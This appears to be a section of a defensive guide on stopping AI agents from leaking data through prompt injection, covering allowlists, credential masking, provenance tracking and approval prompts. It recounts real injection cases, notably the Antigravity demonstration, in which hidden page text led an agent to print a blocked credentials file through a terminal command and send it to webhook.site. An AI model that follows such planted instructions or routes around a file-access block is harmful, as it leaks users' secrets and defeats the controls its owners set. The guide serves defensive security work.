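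GitHub's agent starts with the broadest access of the three once the sandbox in Claude Code is on, but when its firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a useful warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. Since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators can control the firewall for all their repositories, though by default it is still controlled separately for each repository.

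### When a permitted site accepts uploads

An allowlist prevents exfiltration only if the permitted sites won't pass data to an attacker. But many sites let anyone open an account, and an attacker's account is on the same host as everyone else's. The hostile text only has to give the agent the attacker's key for the service. PromptArmor describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent sent a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through Anthropic's API, which the agent was allowed to use. Darktrace's test with Claude Code used the same permitted host.

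OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in the "Common dependencies" preset for Codex's cloud version, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. PromptArmor rates the preset a high risk, partly because the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak from Codex through azure.com. An attacker also knows that many users choose this preset, so a single method would work against all of them.

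Permitting a shared cloud domain is a common mistake in allowlists that companies write themselves. A company that wants its agent to use one storage bucket may permit every address under `amazonaws.com`. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* explains that any customer of the provider, including an attacker, can register an address there. Cursor's documentation tells customers to permit the exact host of the bucket where its agents upload screenshots and videos, because a wildcard would allow access to every bucket in the region.

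Email, chat and ticket systems pose the same problem. *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud* (Ben Naim, 2026) describes a hypothetical but realistic customer support agent that reads a hostile ticket and emails a summary of 2,400 customer records to an outsider. The company's mail gateway has to be on the allowlist, so the network filter lets the email through.

### Antigravity's default list

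In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents that could control a browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows that the browser's default allowlist included webhook.site, a request-capture service. Willison (2025) drew attention to the report on 25 November.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asked Antigravity's agent to add an Oracle feature to a program and gave it a link to a guide. The page hid instructions in one-point type that told the agent to collect code and credentials for a fictitious tool. Antigravity's settings stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the credentials file, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead. It then put the contents into a webhook.site address and had the browser open that address. The browser permitted the visit because webhook.site was on its list of allowed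 sites.

The attack needed the browser tools to be on, and the researchers had accepted the default settings that Google recommended. They also found three other ways to get data out without the browser. Removing webhook.site would have stopped this version of the attack but left those three open.

Google first responded by disclosing the risk. Antigravity warned new users about data exfiltration, and PromptArmor published without the usual private report because Google had indicated that it already knew about the problem. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* records that Google began listing known issues publicly after researchers reported them, and said its team was working on fixes.

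In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) reported three further flaws that Google patched and two that it left unpatched because it didn't consider them to cross a security boundary. An unofficial 2026 copy of Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains on its servers, and an allowlist that the user can edit and optionally fill with default entries. These accounts don't establish whether Google removed webhook.site from the default list, so an owner should check the file.

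### Narrowing what a permitted site can receive

An owner can restrict a permitted service to the company's own accounts. GitHub's firewall accepts rules for a single path, so an agent could download packages from one project on a host but not from another. A decrypting proxy can replace whatever key the agent sends with the company's key, so that an upload meant for an attacker's account fails or goes to the company's account instead. For email, a harness can permit replies only to the customer who opened the ticket, which would have stopped the leak in Ben Naim's example without anyone examining the message.

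Operators can also permit only the HTTP methods that read data. Codex's cloud setting can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks most uploads and posts. A GET request can still carry data in its URL, but the attacker usually can't read a permitted site's server log, so the leak works only if the site passes the data on. Some sites do, as PromptArmor points out: a link to a pre-filled Google Form can deliver data to the form's owner through docs.google.com.

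A proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to limit which HTTP methods it can use. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that Codex's read-only mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't inspect the traffic it carries. Blocking POST requests can also break legitimate work, since Git normally sends one when it downloads a project over HTTPS.

Caps on each session reduce what a successful attack can take. In Ben Naim's example, the agent normally sends about 40 emails a day of 200 to 800 bytes each, and the stolen summary is 28 kilobytes. A cap of 800 bytes per message would block it. The agent could split the summary into 35 messages, but under a daily cap of 50 emails only about ten would fit, or 8 kilobytes. The caps would also block an unusually long legitimate reply, and they do nothing to stop the theft of a key.

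### Keeping credentials outside the agent

An agent can't leak a key it never holds. Before the agent phase begins, Codex's cloud version removes the secrets that users configured for setup. This control is simple and strong, but it leaves an agent without the password it needs to test a program against a live database.

A *credential broker* lets the agent use a key without having it. Claude Code's sandbox has a form of this called masking:

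1. The sandbox gives each command a random placeholder instead of the real key.
2. The command sends its request with the placeholder, as it would with a real key.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and, if the destination is one that the user has chosen for that key, substitutes the real value.

A placeholder is worthless to an attacker, but the user has to name the destinations for each key. Otherwise the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every permitted host, and an attacker who can read the requests to one of those hosts gets the key.

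Some services, such as AWS, are harder to support. Each AWS request carries a signature calculated from the key and the contents, so the proxy has to sign it again with the real key, which it can't do for some kinds of upload. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask credentials stored in files, so it blocks access to them instead. Masking also requires a decryption setting that Anthropic labels experimental.

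Although the broker protects the key, an agent that can read customer records through it can still read them on an attacker's instructions, and may send them out by another route. The key should therefore have narrow permissions too. After Darktrace's test, its chief AI officer told Help Net Security that companies should treat AI platform keys as seriously as production credentials and make them as short-lived as possible.

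Owners also have to find the credentials stored on the computer. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost all of the computer's files, including credential files, and it has no built-in list of files to protect. The sandbox can limit where commands send those credentials, but Anthropic cautions that any setup with outbound access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

### Separating untrusted text from the network

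Prompt injection can leak data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can read private data, and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak, even if the owner doesn't know which text was hostile.

A company could, for example, have one agent read supplier websites without access to internal files, and another compare the prices with confidential budgets without access to the internet. The first should pass on only numbers and product codes, because a written summary can carry an instruction from a website to the second agent. Shared storage can also undo the separation. Ben Naim warns that an agent may write private data to a wiki or search index that more people can read, or hand it to another agent that has the outbound access it lacks.

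By default, Codex's web search reads OpenAI's stored copies of web results instead of sending requests to live pages, so a newly planted page is less likely to reach the model. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. An agent that needs today's prices or a page published this morning can't rely on stored copies.

### Tracking where a request came from

Complete separation is too strict for an assistant that has to read a document and then send an email. The harness can instead record where each value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of the quarterly accounts to her manager, and a shared document contains an instruction to copy in an outside address. The manager's address came from the user's request, and the outside address came from the document. If the harness only allows recipients that came from the user, it blocks the outside address, however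 reasonable the instruction sounds.

Exact values such as addresses are easy to trace, but free text is harder because the model can rewrite a secret in new words. A cautious harness could treat all output as untrusted once the model has read any outside text, but a research agent would then lose its network tools after reading its first page.

A less restrictive design has the model write its plan before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and passes along the contents of documents without letting them change the steps. This works for a task like "send this report to my manager", but not for one whose steps are in the outside text, such as following an online guide, which is what the user in the Antigravity demonstration wanted the agent to do.

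The harness can apply a similar rule to web addresses and fetch only those that the user typed or that appeared in full on an earlier page. The model then can't leak a secret by writing it into an address. An attacker could still put many links on a page and learn something from which one the agent opens, but a choice among 64 links conveys only 6 bits, about one character of a typical key. Leaking a 40-character key would take about 40 fetches instead of one, and a limit on requests per session could stop that.

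### Approval prompts

When a control's rules don't settle whether to allow an action, it can prompt the user to decide. The proxy in Anthropic's Claude Code asks for confirmation when a command needs a new domain, and Codex asks before a command uses the network. These prompts are most useful when they are rare and show the full destination.

Frequent approval prompts train people to click yes. Suppose an agent raises 60 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. Reading each one for 20 seconds takes 20 minutes a day, and the user sees a hostile prompt about once every 167 working days, or eight months, after thousands of prompts that were safe to approve.

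Users also look for ways to switch prompts off. In *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected to approving websites one by one and was told that the per-site list was intentional. The user was also told that another mode would run all browser actions without asking, but that the agent could then send data anywhere. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when to involve a person. Its interface also encouraged users to run several agents in the background, and PromptArmor thought it "extremely implausible" that they would review every action.

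A second model can answer some of the prompts. Codex has an optional reviewer that checks requests for signs of data exfiltration and credential theft, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. In Claude Code's auto mode, each command lists the extra hosts it needs, and a model reviews the command and the list together. Approval opens those hosts for that command only, which is narrower than most people's permanent allowlists. The reviewing model has to recognise attacks and can make mistakes, but it only reviews requests that the fixed limits have already stopped.

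### What deny-by-default costs

Blocking all outbound connections except those to listed hosts covers attacks nobody has seen, because a new attacker domain is blocked just as a known one is. The owner's work grows with the number of sites the agent needs, not the number of hostile sites. An agent that does one job, such as sorting invoices, may need only three or four hosts for years. A missing entry gets noticed because it breaks a task, but an overly broad one causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. When OpenAI first offered internet access in Codex in 2025, Willison called its off-by-default setting sensible.

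The argument against restricting an agent's network access is that legitimate software contacts more places, in more ways, than its owner expects. OpenAI concedes that finding the right domains can take "some trial and error". In *Codex internet access not working*, a user reported that requests failed even after he switched on internet access and added the host to the list of allowed domains. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that fail in its sandbox. Most database drivers, plain SSH connections and Docker don't work at all, and on macOS the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail too. Neither company says how often these failures interrupt a task, so an organisation has to measure the disruption to its own work.

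When a tool doesn't work in the sandbox, the workaround can weaken security. Anthropic's usual remedy is to exclude the tool from the sandbox, so it runs with the user's full access. If the exception covers a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. A strict default with a dozen such exceptions may protect less than a slightly looser default with none.

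Allowlists also need upkeep, especially for agents that browse. *Browser Allow List not available*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes adding hundreds of addresses to Antigravity's list by hand and finding no way to add them in bulk. Few people would check whether each of several hundred addresses could be used to upload data.

An agent that handles customer records or production keys should start with no network access, and its owner should add the exact hosts it needs. A research agent that has to visit new sites can have open access to the web if it holds no secrets and can't reach internal systems. Coding agents are harder to restrict because they hold private code and need many outside packages. A company can have them download from one internal package registry instead of dozens of public hosts. The company controls the registry and outsiders can't open accounts there, but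 someone has to keep it supplied with packages.

Ben Naim recommends observing each agent's normal behaviour and then setting limits for that agent based on it, since a sales assistant may send 50 emails a day and a support agent only three. Observing first reveals forgotten dependencies before they cause failures. An owner still has to check for two problems by hand. The limits would block a quarterly task that did not run during the observation period. A leak already under way during that period would be treated as normal behaviour, so somebody has to read the list of destinations before approving it.
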